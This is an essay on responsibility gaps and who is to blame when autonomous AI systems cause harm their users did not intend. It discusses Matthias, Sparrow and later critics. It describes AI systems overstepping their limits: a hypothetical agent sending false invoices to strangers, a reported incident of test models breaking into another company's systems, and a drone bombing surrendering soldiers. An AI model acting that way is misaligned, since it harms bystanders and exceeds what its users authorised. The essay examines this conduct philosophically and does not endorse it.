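# Responsibility gaps when autonomous AI systems act beyond their users' intentions

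## The view of AI as a tool, and what makes a person responsible for harm

A responsibility gap is a case in which a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, yet nobody meets the conditions for it. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether AI systems create such gaps. Suppose one person tells an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions as it carries out a task over many steps, to send false invoices to a hundred strangers. A shopkeeper asks the same agent to collect her unpaid bills, and when it runs out of real debtors, it also sends false invoices to a hundred strangers. The victims lose the same amount of money in both cases. The person who ordered the fraud is plainly to blame, but it is much less clear who is to blame in the shopkeeper's case. She started the agent but never wanted it to send false invoices, and the fault might lie with her, with the company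 that built the agent, or with nobody.

The ordered fraud is misuse, which is harm that a user intends and brings about with a system's help. A user is the person who gives the system its task or starts it running. The shopkeeper's agent took a misaligned action, which is a harmful action that no user intended and that a system takes in pursuit of its task or a learned goal.

### The tool view and its rule

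The simplest answer to both cases is the tool view, which holds that an AI system is an instrument, like a hammer or a car, so whoever uses it is responsible for what it does.

The view of AI as a tool rests on a rule much older than AI. Andreas Matthias described this rule in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the paper that gave the problem its name, before arguing that it fails for learning machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences. If it has a construction flaw and departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. One of his examples is a candle. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is fully responsible, because everybody knows what a burning candle may do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't ordinarily explode.

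Both halves of the rule depend on control. An operating manual lists how the machine will react to what the operator does, and this information transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who then switches the machine on as the manual directs accepts responsibility for the results. For a candle, a shared understanding of how it behaves serves the same purpose as a manual.

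Under the traditional rule, there is not always someone responsible, even when the machine does not learn. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He concludes that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost collectively, as it does through taxes and insurance. The claim that somebody is at fault for every harm done with a machine therefore goes further than the traditional rule.

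### Who holds the view

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an early and unusually blunt statement of the view that AI is a tool in "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He discussed five common concerns about AI's risks and dismissed four of them. AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he wrote, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He accepted the fifth, that bad people will do bad things with AI. "Technology is a tool", he wrote, and people have used tools for good and ill since fire and rocks. He thought existing criminal law dealt with most of this risk, since hacking into the Pentagon or stealing from a bank is a crime whatever the means. Every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already illegal.

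In his 2023 essay, Andreessen discusses the idea of a machine that decides to kill people, which he calls a category error, and criminals who use AI as a powerful new tool. He doesn't discuss an honest user whose AI does something criminal, a case that was perhaps easy to overlook at the time.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The columnist Casey Newton collected some of the reactions in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One person told Newton that it was a category error to see intent in the machine: "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Another objected that the system was not sentient and had picked up its behaviour from hacker stories and science fiction.

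Several writers took a similar line that autumn. Eoin Higgins wrote in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026) that AI cannot "take independent actions". The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) argued that agents act within parameters that people set, and that it is up to those people to set them correctly. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli cited a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". She compared the agents in the news to a young relative with good pattern recognition and plenty of motivation who had worked out how to get onto a hotel's wireless network. The comparison was meant to make talk of machines "going rogue" seem less dramatic, and it does that well enough. But it is an odd comparison for the view of AI as a tool, because a child who gets online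 without asking is not an instrument of the adults in the room.

Andreessen wanted to keep regulators away from developers, the organisations that design and train AI systems, so he put the responsibility on criminals. Higgins and Navaroli, by contrast, worry that talk of rogue machines lets developers escape responsibility. Both positions rest on the premise that the machine is only a thing, which suggests that the premise alone does not settle which human should answer for harm.

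The economist John Quiggin gives the most careful version in *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026). Suppose someone types "find Australian medicine statistics" into a chatbot and the result is a breach of the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Quiggin argues that either the person who entered the prompt or the corporation that produced the code made a mistake, and that whoever made it should pay for the damage. If nobody can work out which, the two should be jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can claim the whole loss from either and they can divide the cost afterwards. This adds to the operator and manufacturer rule a way to assign liability when it is unclear who was at fault. It claims less than the strict tool view, since it allows that the user may have done nothing wrong, provided that the developer did.

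### Why misaligned action does not fit

The tool view can account for misuse, because the user forms the intention and the machine only carries it out. Someone who uses an AI agent to commit fraud is still responsible for the fraud. The view can also account for defects, because the traditional rule already covers defective products, such as a candle that explodes.

The shopkeeper did not intend the false invoices, so she did not misuse the agent. It is also hard to say what was defective about the agent, since nothing in it broke. The agent found a way round an obstacle to its task, which is roughly what people buy agents for. Quiggin himself writes that the purpose of giving a program a task is to get past whatever stands in the way, and that a program will treat external restraints as more obstacles. He adds that nobody can inspect the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model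 and work out why it acted as it did. Both remarks seem right, but they are hard to reconcile with his claim that one of the two parties must have made a mistake. If the program did the kind of thing it was for, and nobody could have told from its internals that it would do it this way, it is unclear what the mistake was.

Quiggin places the mistake earlier, in releasing the system at all. He calls the conduct of AI corporations reckless negligence, and expects that in most cases the only cure is to give up abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments for the user. Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps is over whether a person can be at fault for releasing a system they know will sometimes do harm, when they can't tell what harm it will do or when.

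A defender of the tool view could also stretch "defect" to cover every harmful act that no user wanted, which would make the manufacturer responsible for all misaligned actions. But as Matthias states the rule, a defect is a departure from a specification, and no manual lists what an agent will do when it meets an obstacle. If the specification amounts to "do the task and harm nobody", every harm is a defect by definition. This might be a sensible way to decide who pays, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at the company acted badly.

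The shopkeeper's agent could send the invoices without wanting anything, so Andreessen's claim that machines have no wants doesn't help either. Newton replies similarly in Platformer that the models attacked another company because developers train them to achieve objectives, whatever one calls this. Newton adds that the labs can be responsible without being fully in control. Those two claims seem compatible, but most accounts of responsibility require some control, so anyone who asserts both has to explain how much is enough.

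### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about much of what makes a person morally responsible, but most accounts share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). First, the person's conduct must be causally connected to the outcome, and the person must have had some control over events. Second, the person must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. Third, the person must have been free to act. The first and third together make up the control condition, which requires that the person could have acted otherwise and so changed what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the conduct might lead to.

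Computers strained both conditions long before AI agents existed. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might not have killed anyone without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she had become used to them. She was operating the machine but did not notice when it was set to give an overdose.

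How the knowledge condition applies also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new, and it spread much faster than he or she expected. Not foreseeing this may have been a partial excuse then, but it would not be one today, because programmers now know what worms do. Similarly, a shopkeeper who had never heard of an AI agent acting beyond its user's intentions should have a better excuse than one who had read about several cases.

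The shopkeeper had control in a limited sense, because nobody would have received a false invoice if she had left the agent switched off. But the same is true of everyone who starts a machine, including the owner of the exploding candle, so this control cannot be enough to make her blameworthy. Her blame depends mostly on what she should have known, and the answer depends a good deal on how one describes the risk. It is common knowledge by now that agents sometimes do harmful things, but perhaps nobody, even at the developer, knew that this agent would invent debts if it ran out of real ones. There may also be a deployer between the developer and the shopkeeper, an organisation that puts the system into service and sets what it may do, with its own partial knowledge and control.

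### Causing a harm, deserving blame, explaining and paying

People use "responsible" in several senses, and one can apply to a person when another does not. The shopkeeper is a cause of the fraud, in that it would not have happened without her. Whether she is culpable, or rightly open to moral blame, depends on the two conditions. Even if she is blameless, she may be accountable, which means she has a duty to explain what happened and answer for it. Her victims can reasonably ask her how the invoices came to be sent in her name. She may also be liable, which means she has a legal duty to compensate them, even if she is not culpable.

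Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and says so in a footnote. This is harmless for some purposes, but it becomes a problem when someone answers a question about blame with a proposal about compensation, as Quiggin's tie-breaker arguably does. Making two parties jointly liable when nobody can tell which of them erred compensates the victim but leaves open whether either of them erred.

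Maritime law shows that compensation can be separated from blame. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe how a claimant can sue a ship itself. If the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the vessel or its cargo seized and sold to pay the judgment. No one supposes that the ship is conscious or did wrong. Courts needed a defendant they could reach, because owners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a similar approach might suit an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then causes harm. A court could seize the agent's operating funds. This would compensate the victims at least in part, but it would not settle who was to blame.

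### What counts as a gap

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading moral theories allow us to attribute to any person or group and the amount that, by robust intuition, somebody should bear. The paper illustrates this with a storm that destroys a house even though everyone took reasonable precautions. The owner may badly want someone to blame, but nobody on any side of the debate thinks anyone should be blamed. The case is not a responsibility gap because there is no robust intuition that somebody should bear responsibility for the harm.

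Because the definition concerns amounts of blame, a gap can exist even when some people are partly at fault. In March 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Some blame could be assigned, but much less than the deaths seemed to warrant.

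The obvious weakness is the reliance on intuition. Someone who holds the tool view can reply that our sense that somebody must answer for the false invoices is no better than the house owner's wish to blame someone for the storm. Da Silva specifies "robust" intuitions to meet this objection, and adds that they should plausibly be justified, but we cannot determine from a definition which intuitions about machines pass that test.

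Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has treated several distinct problems as one. They call the problem Matthias described the culpability gap. Their example is an avoidable road crash with an automated car. The driver uses an assistance system from one company, with digital systems from another and machine learning from a third, which uses data from other drivers. One public agency regulates the roads, and another issued the licence. Each party can truthfully say that it could not have predicted or prevented the crash. In their view, bureaucracies and corporations already produced culpability gaps before learning machines did, and AI adds new versions along with a new kind of opacity.

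Their other gaps concern explanation and duty:

- A moral accountability gap opens when AI leaves people less able to explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system.
- In a public accountability gap it is citizens who cannot get an explanation from the state. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it made mistakes the contractors could not or would not disclose why.
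- The active responsibility gap looks forward, to duties that people fail to see or are unable to meet. A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that limiting the harm her products do is no part of her job. A soldier knows that he must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but lacks the training, or cannot resist pressure from superiors to use it otherwise.

Da Silva objects to grouping all four gaps together because solving one may not solve another. Rules that require explainable AI might give the welfare claimant the reasons for the decision but still leave nobody to blame for the error. This seems right, and it is a good reason to treat culpability separately. But the objection can obscure how the gaps affect each other. The manager who never considered harm plausibly should have known it could happen, so a failure of active responsibility may be the fault that seemed to be missing.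 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that if the people who design and run these systems can easily excuse themselves, they will over time have less reason to take care, and finding a scapegoat will become more tempting.

When an AI system causes harm, we can ask whether a user was responsible, whether anyone else was responsible, and whom a court could make pay. If the strict tool view is correct, a user is always culpable. Quiggin's version allows for a blameless user, as long as someone at the developer or the deployer was at fault. If nobody was at fault, but it still seems that somebody should answer for the harm, there is a responsibility gap, even if the victims are fully compensated.

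## The learning elevator: Matthias's argument of 2004 and the replies

Matthias used an office elevator as an example of a machine that nobody could fairly answer for. Some tall buildings already had elevators whose software studied the traffic and adjusted itself to keep waits short. Suppose that one of them leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. Nothing in the elevator has broken. It was learning, as its makers intended, and its software has changed its own settings many times since the manufacturer installed it. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted what would happen that morning. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this delay.

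The elevator uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, gets a score for the results, in this case higher for shorter waits, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In a fuller version of the example, the tower has ninety floors and sixteen elevators, and a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week. A good system will learn to leave idle cars waiting there. After the conference, the program can unlearn this habit only by making mistakes. It sends cars to an empty floor, people elsewhere wait longer, the score drops and the habit fades.

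A program that never risked a bad choice could not have learned to serve the conference. Matthias therefore calls errors an unavoidable feature of reinforcement learning. In ordinary programming, an error means that somebody wrote a wrong line, which a programmer can find and fix. The creator of a learning system has to permit errors so that the system can stay in service and improve.

Learning during use also makes the operating manual outdated. A manual printed in January might describe the elevator's rules at the time, but by March the elevator follows different rules, which the people in the building have unintentionally shaped. The manufacturer no longer has control over the elevator, and the building manager never gains the control that the manual was supposed to provide. On this account, control has passed partly to the machine and partly to its surroundings.

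Matthias thinks that programmers lost control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, but the designer of a neural network can only test it from outside, because what the network has learned is spread across many numerical weights. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights after delivery, so earlier test results go out of date. If the software also moves by itself, on the internet or on another planet, its creator may not find out about a failure until long afterwards.

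### A Mars vehicle, a cancer test and a robot dog

The paper has three more examples, which are less alike than they first appear. One is the Mars vehicle from the discussion of the traditional rule, except that it can now learn. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how hard the crossing was, and steers around ground that looks difficult. It still falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the vehicle gathered the misleading data itself after it landed. This is a fair excuse, but the example doesn't show much about learning, since Matthias thinks nobody was responsible for the loss of the remote-controlled vehicle either.

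Matthias's next example is a machine that checks microscope images of biopsies for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers set it to report cancer in uncertain cases, so it very rarely misses a cancer but more often alarms a healthy patient, which can cause the patient great expense and distress. Matthias excuses the programmers because they did the best they could and everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand. This excuse differs from the elevator manufacturer's, because the programmers knew about the false alarms and accepted them deliberately. If they are blameless, it is mainly because they chose a good trade-off rather than because they lacked control.

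The robot dog is based on AIBO, a toy that Sony sold from 1999. AIBO could learn to respond to words, and in experiments it learned new ways of walking, such as across deep carpets. Matthias imagines an advanced version that finds that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

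The robot dog is the closest of the four machines to the shopkeeper's agent that sent false invoices, because the harm comes from a solution that works, as galloping does save the battery. But it is hard to believe that nobody at the company could have foreseen that a robot free to choose its own speed might run into a child.

### The argument in steps

Matthias doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

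1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it. They must have known the particular facts and been able to choose differently.
2. If a machine changes its own rules during use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Such a machine will make errors, and its makers cannot remove them without removing its ability to learn.
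4. People often cannot supervise the machine closely enough to catch the errors, because it is too fast for them, has information they lack, or works where no expert is available.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
6. So there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Without the claims about errors, supervision and giving up the machines, we could blame the designer for a flaw, the operator for not watching, or both for using the machine at all. The argument also assumes that the machine itself cannot be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, defends this assumption by arguing that blaming something makes sense only if blame or punishment can affect it, and that neither affects today's machines.

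Society could clearly give up some of these machines. A fixed program can run an elevator, though passengers would wait longer. The cancer test is much harder to give up, because for a patient in a remote district the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. In a footnote about the test, Matthias says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Perhaps so, but society makes such decisions through particular people and organizations, such as the regulator that approves the test and the hospital that buys it, and they can decide carefully or carelessly.

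The fact that a learning machine must make some errors also does not show that its makers could not have prevented this one. The elevator's score measures overall waiting time, so a half-hour wait (1,800 seconds) is offset if 600 other passengers each save three seconds. By that measure, which the manufacturer chose, stranding the executive may not have been an error. The manufacturer could have added a fixed rule, which learning could not change, to send a car to any call left unanswered for five minutes. Matthias writes that the manufacturer could not have predicted or averted the outcome, but with such a rule it could have averted the half-hour wait without predicting it.

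The claim that learning during use removes prediction and control is true of particular events, but manufacturers can't predict or control those in many machines that don't learn either. Nobody can say what a conventional elevator will be doing at 10.15 next Tuesday, since that depends on who presses which buttons. When the elevator learns, the manufacturer also loses the ability to work out from a known rule how it would respond to a given pattern of calls. That makes the machine harder to check beforehand and to explain afterwards. But the manufacturer still decides what earns a good score, which actions the software may take and how quickly its settings may change.

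### Foreseeing the kind of error without the instance

A more serious objection concerns Matthias's first premise, that responsible people must know the particular facts surrounding their actions. Nobody can know in advance which passenger a learning elevator will strand, but the manufacturer can know that it will occasionally strand somebody. In ordinary life, such general knowledge is often enough for blame. A factory owner who poisons a river is to blame for the illnesses downstream even without knowing who will drink the water.

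The cancer test shows how much a deployer can know in this way. In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses the test on 10,000 patients who do not have cancer, and it knows from trials that the test wrongly reports cancer in 2% of such patients. It can therefore expect about 200 wrong diagnoses. If the errors are independent, the total will fall between 170 and 230 in more than 95% of such groups. Nobody can say which patients will be misdiagnosed, and each patient has only a 2% chance of an error.

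Matthias anticipates and rejects an appeal to statistics in a footnote. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he says, a given elevator could still make an error, so the figure doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. But the clinic's statistics are useful. Suppose another 100 patients do have cancer and the test finds them all. About 300 people then test positive, and two-thirds of them are healthy. The clinic can tell all 300 that their result is more likely wrong than right. It can also send only their slides to a pathologist in a distant city, who would otherwise have had to read 10,100.

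This also weakens the claim that supervision is impossible. Matthias considers having an expert confirm the machine's diagnoses, but objects that nobody would need the machine if there were an expert for every machine. He treats checking as all or nothing, but the clinic needs an expert for only about 3% of its cases. If it skips those checks and a healthy man sells his farm to pay for treatment, the clinic can hardly defend itself by saying that it didn't know which patient would be misdiagnosed.

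Foreseeing a harm doesn't always make someone blameworthy for it. Suppose the clinic warns its patients and has an expert check the positive results, but five healthy people still get a wrong diagnosis. The clinic foresaw such errors but is probably not to blame for them, since the alternative was to leave 100 cancers undiagnosed. This is probably not a responsibility gap either. Da Silva's definition requires a robust intuition that somebody should bear responsibility, and many people would think of the five errors as they think of the side effects of a good vaccine. So when a deployer knows the error rate, either it took too little care and is at fault, or it took enough care and the harm is a misfortune. That leaves little room for a gap, except where nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm.

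Matthias concedes part of this in another footnote. He says the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the operating manual doesn't properly advertise the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. The distinction has some merit, because a company that sells a dangerous elevator without a warning has done the same wrong whether or not anyone is ever stranded. One might therefore blame it for the sale but not for the half hour someone spends stranded. But we don't usually separate the two so neatly. We blame a drunk driver who kills someone for the death as well as for the driving, although the driver had no idea who would be on the road.

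*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives an example of this sort. A driver with epilepsy sets out knowing that he might have a seizure. A few minutes later he has one, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the collision, but he had been able to weigh the risk and had chosen to drive. The handbook chapter concludes that people can be responsible for events they set in motion but can no longer control, and that this also applies to people who use autonomous machines. Such machines may act unpredictably, but the kinds of accident they can cause are limited, and users have a duty to find out what they are.

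This seems right about control. But the driver is to blame largely because it was unreasonable for him to drive. If a doctor had cleared him after ten years without a seizure, most of us would blame him much less, or not at all, even though he knew that a seizure was possible. The chapter generalizes from this example, claiming that people who take risks accept responsibility for them. Taken literally, this would make every careful motorist blameworthy for an unavoidable crash, since every motorist knows that cars sometimes hit people. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and people often disagree about this for new machines.

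Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how broadly its kind is described. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "the agent may do something bad", and almost none is if it is as narrow as "the agent will bill strangers when it runs out of real debtors". A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The elevator may leave someone waiting too long" suggests the five-minute rule. "The agent may write to people who owe nothing" suggests that the shopkeeper should check the list of recipients before anything goes out, and she would not need to foresee the invented debts to do that. Some harms will still be new in kind by this test, and the handbook chapter allows that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

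### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, divides the debate into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. It counts Matthias among the fatalists. This is a little unfair, since he argues only that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close the gap, and he ends his paper by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation to address it.

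Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks for a clear example of a gap, though he doesn't deny that gaps exist. He imagines an engineer who single-handedly designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle. She cannot predict its behaviour precisely, and she makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was, and she would be even more to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt people. Königs infers that a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Anyone who believes in gaps should therefore identify conduct that is blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and he thinks nobody has done so.

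The best answer probably comes from Matthias's remarks about error. A company is careless if it ships a conventional elevator knowing that mistakes in the program will sometimes strand passengers, because it could have corrected them first. A company that ships a learning elevator with the same knowledge may have taken every reasonable care, because it could not have shipped a version without mistakes. This argument has the form that Königs asks for. But the company is excused only for the errors that remain after it has added fixed limits, tested the machine and warned its customers, so the gap is much smaller than the one in the 2004 paper.

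Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, makes the bolder claim that nobody could take the care Königs asks of the engineer. He argues that, by definition, no one can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. In his view, its actions are causally uncoupled from its origins, and even a company run by saints would have no control over them. He grants that a learning elevator will tend to produce short waits, but thinks it could still act unexpectedly.

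This secures the gap but leaves out the elevator, since no elevator is autonomous in that sense. Its behaviour depends on the score that the manufacturer chose and on its factory settings. A manufacturer can also measure and limit a tendency. As remedies, Champagne suggests that people can refrain from releasing such machines, and that we can demand in advance that whoever releases them answer for the results. If so, someone who releases one without good reason has done something wrong, which is close to what Königs said about the careless engineer.

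The two also disagree about whether gaps matter if they exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that gaps give people less reason to take care. Königs replies that gaps don't protect careless people, so those who handle the machines still have every reason to be careful. He adds that it might be just to make someone pay for a harm they aren't to blame for.

This is convincing as a point about what people deserve. But incentives also depend on what victims can prove. If nobody can trace a harm to a particular decision, a careless company may look exactly like a careful one that had bad luck, and its managers will know this.

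Champagne objects that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. Whether he is right depends on the definition. Königs counts as a gap any case in which nobody is responsible because of a system's autonomy, whether or not anyone ought to be. On that definition, the clinic's five remaining errors might be a gap, and a harmless one in the sense that nobody has escaped blame they deserved. On Da Silva's definition, a gap exists only if somebody ought to be responsible, so every gap is a problem. Königs notes that if a gap required an appropriate demand for responsibility, his claim would be that gaps do not exist. He and Champagne therefore disagree less in substance than it seems.

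Such confusions may be a reason to give up the term. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control in a similar way would help with Matthias's examples. The programmers of the cancer test knew about the errors they were accepting, while the elevator's manufacturer complains that it could neither predict nor control what the elevator did.

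*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a further reason not to worry about responsibility gaps. In its view, holding people responsible has two purposes, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity. If an algorithm rejects all applications from women, a programmer may be able to fix it, which would prevent further harm without punishing anyone. Affirming dignity doesn't strictly require a culprit either, since a funeral also affirms the value of the person who died.

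Both replies only partly succeed. The chapter admits that a system may have so many layers that its designer can't find or repair the fault. A funeral honours someone who died of old age just as well as someone who was killed, so it doesn't by itself express the judgement that a person was wronged, as blame does. If nobody did anything wrong, though, there may be no such judgement to express.

The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas holds that responsibility gaps are inevitable, unproblematic and not new. In an analogy of his that Champagne reports, a soldier shoots an arrow into a war zone and it kills someone. If she took all reasonable precautions, she is not responsible for the death, and neither is a soldier who takes the same care in deploying an AI that unexpectedly malfunctions. People have always risked causing harm with things they could not call back, and we have managed to live with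 some of these harms being nobody's fault.

Champagne replies that an arrow can only go wrong, whereas an AI can do harm while functioning as its makers intended. He instead compares AI to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys with minds of their own, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we would not, but this suggests that anyone who did would be to blame, which leaves no responsibility gap. A better reply to Demirtas is that his analogy assumes we know what "all reasonable precautions" are. Archers have known for thousands of years what an arrow can do. For a machine that finds its own solutions, the right precautions may be unclear, and a user who took every precaution known at the time may still have missed one that seems obvious a year later.

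Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a gap, and so disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt such systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of machine. We look for someone who had control at the crucial moment, but we also demand explanations, correct what went wrong and expect people to do better. We can do these last three things after an elevator has stranded someone.

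This is true, and it answers anyone who thinks that learning machines leave us with nothing to do, but it less clearly answers Matthias. If the building manager apologises, explains the half-hour delay and has the software changed, she has met a duty to answer for the elevator, but she did not necessarily deserve blame for the delay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separated culpability from their other three gaps largely for this reason. Tigard's flexible process works best against gaps in explanation and in forward-looking duties.

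### Models that learn before release

Unlike the elevator, today's large AI models do most of their learning before release. The developer trains a model, and its weights then normally stay fixed while people use it. The premise that machines change their own rules during use is therefore mostly false of these models. The elevator's manufacturer could only test a machine that would soon follow different rules, whereas a developer can spend as long as it likes testing the same model it will sell. Because developers have this chance to find out what their product tends to do, we should expect more of them.

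The rest of Matthias's account of lost control still applies. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line or can read it off the weights. Its behaviour also still depends on its surroundings, because the same model will do different things when given different instructions, files and web pages. Testing cannot cover all of these. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts the number of possible inputs to the now-retired GPT-4 at about 1 followed by 640,000 zeros.

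Hilbert nevertheless thinks that responsibility survives, and uses dice to explain why. Someone who makes a die with only one side knows which face will come up. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer shaped the odds by choosing the data, training methods and goals, but did not choose any particular harmful output. The developer is therefore responsible to a degree that depends on what it knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results. The company that deploys the model and the user who writes the prompt are responsible for their own choices in the same graded way.

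This is the distinction between kinds and instances again, and it deals well with the harms that testing has revealed. But we can work out the odds for a die by counting its sides. The developer of a language model chose the process that produces the odds, but doesn't know what they are for the rarest results, which may include the worst ones. Hilbert's point that the chain of human intention behind an output is never broken shows that people's choices shaped the output, but not that any of those people should have expected it.

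*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to users of AI agents and concludes that they cannot be responsible, because even someone who wrote the prompt cannot predict how the agent will act. The agent may depart from the prompt through misalignment, simple errors or hallucinations, or prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that redirects it. The conclusion is too strong, because a user who knows about these causes can foresee several kinds of failure and limit what the agent has access to. But the user's responsibility depends largely on how specific that knowledge is.

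Hilbert suggests that a clear warning about a rare but predictable harm might be enough to move responsibility from the designer to the user. Such a warning would serve part of the purpose of the old operating manual, but only if it described the danger precisely enough for the user to act on it. The shopkeeper would know to check the list of recipients if the warning read "This agent may contact people you did not name", but not if it read "AI can make mistakes".

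## The robot weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raises the same problem as Matthias's elevator example, but the harm is a massacre rather than an executive's missed meeting. An uncrewed aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. It does this for reasons of its own, not because it mistook them for fighters or received a confused order. It may have judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers, or it may have wanted revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whether we should instead try the machine's designers, the officer who sent it out, the machine itself, or nobody.

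He argues that blaming any of the three would be wrong. He also holds that a war is just only if we can hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The aircraft is far more independent than the elevator or any weapon that existed in 2007. Sparrow has in mind a machine that forms and revises something like beliefs, desires and values, and that learns from experience. He thinks a cruise missile that picks its target on arrival raises no new moral questions. He leaves open how autonomous real weapons will become, and argues only that the more autonomous they are, the less anyone else can be held responsible for what they do.

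### The designer

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the designers. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to the people who use it anyway. And if the weapon learns, it may act in ways that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

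The warning only moves responsibility to the commander, as the old operating manual did. The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks because the weapon's developers, unlike parents, can test their creation in thousands of simulated battles before releasing it, and they equip it with bombs.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare robot weapons to bridges. A bridge has to be reliable enough for its purpose but not perfectly reliable, and they call the required reliability its tolerance level. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is at fault. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is at fault. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good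 elsewhere.

Officials would decide how reliably a weapon must avoid killing non-combatants, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the deaths that followed. But if the standard rightly allowed, say, one non-combatant death for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about a malaria drug that gives a small number of patients hallucinations. The company may owe these patients compensation, but it can still be right to sell the drug.

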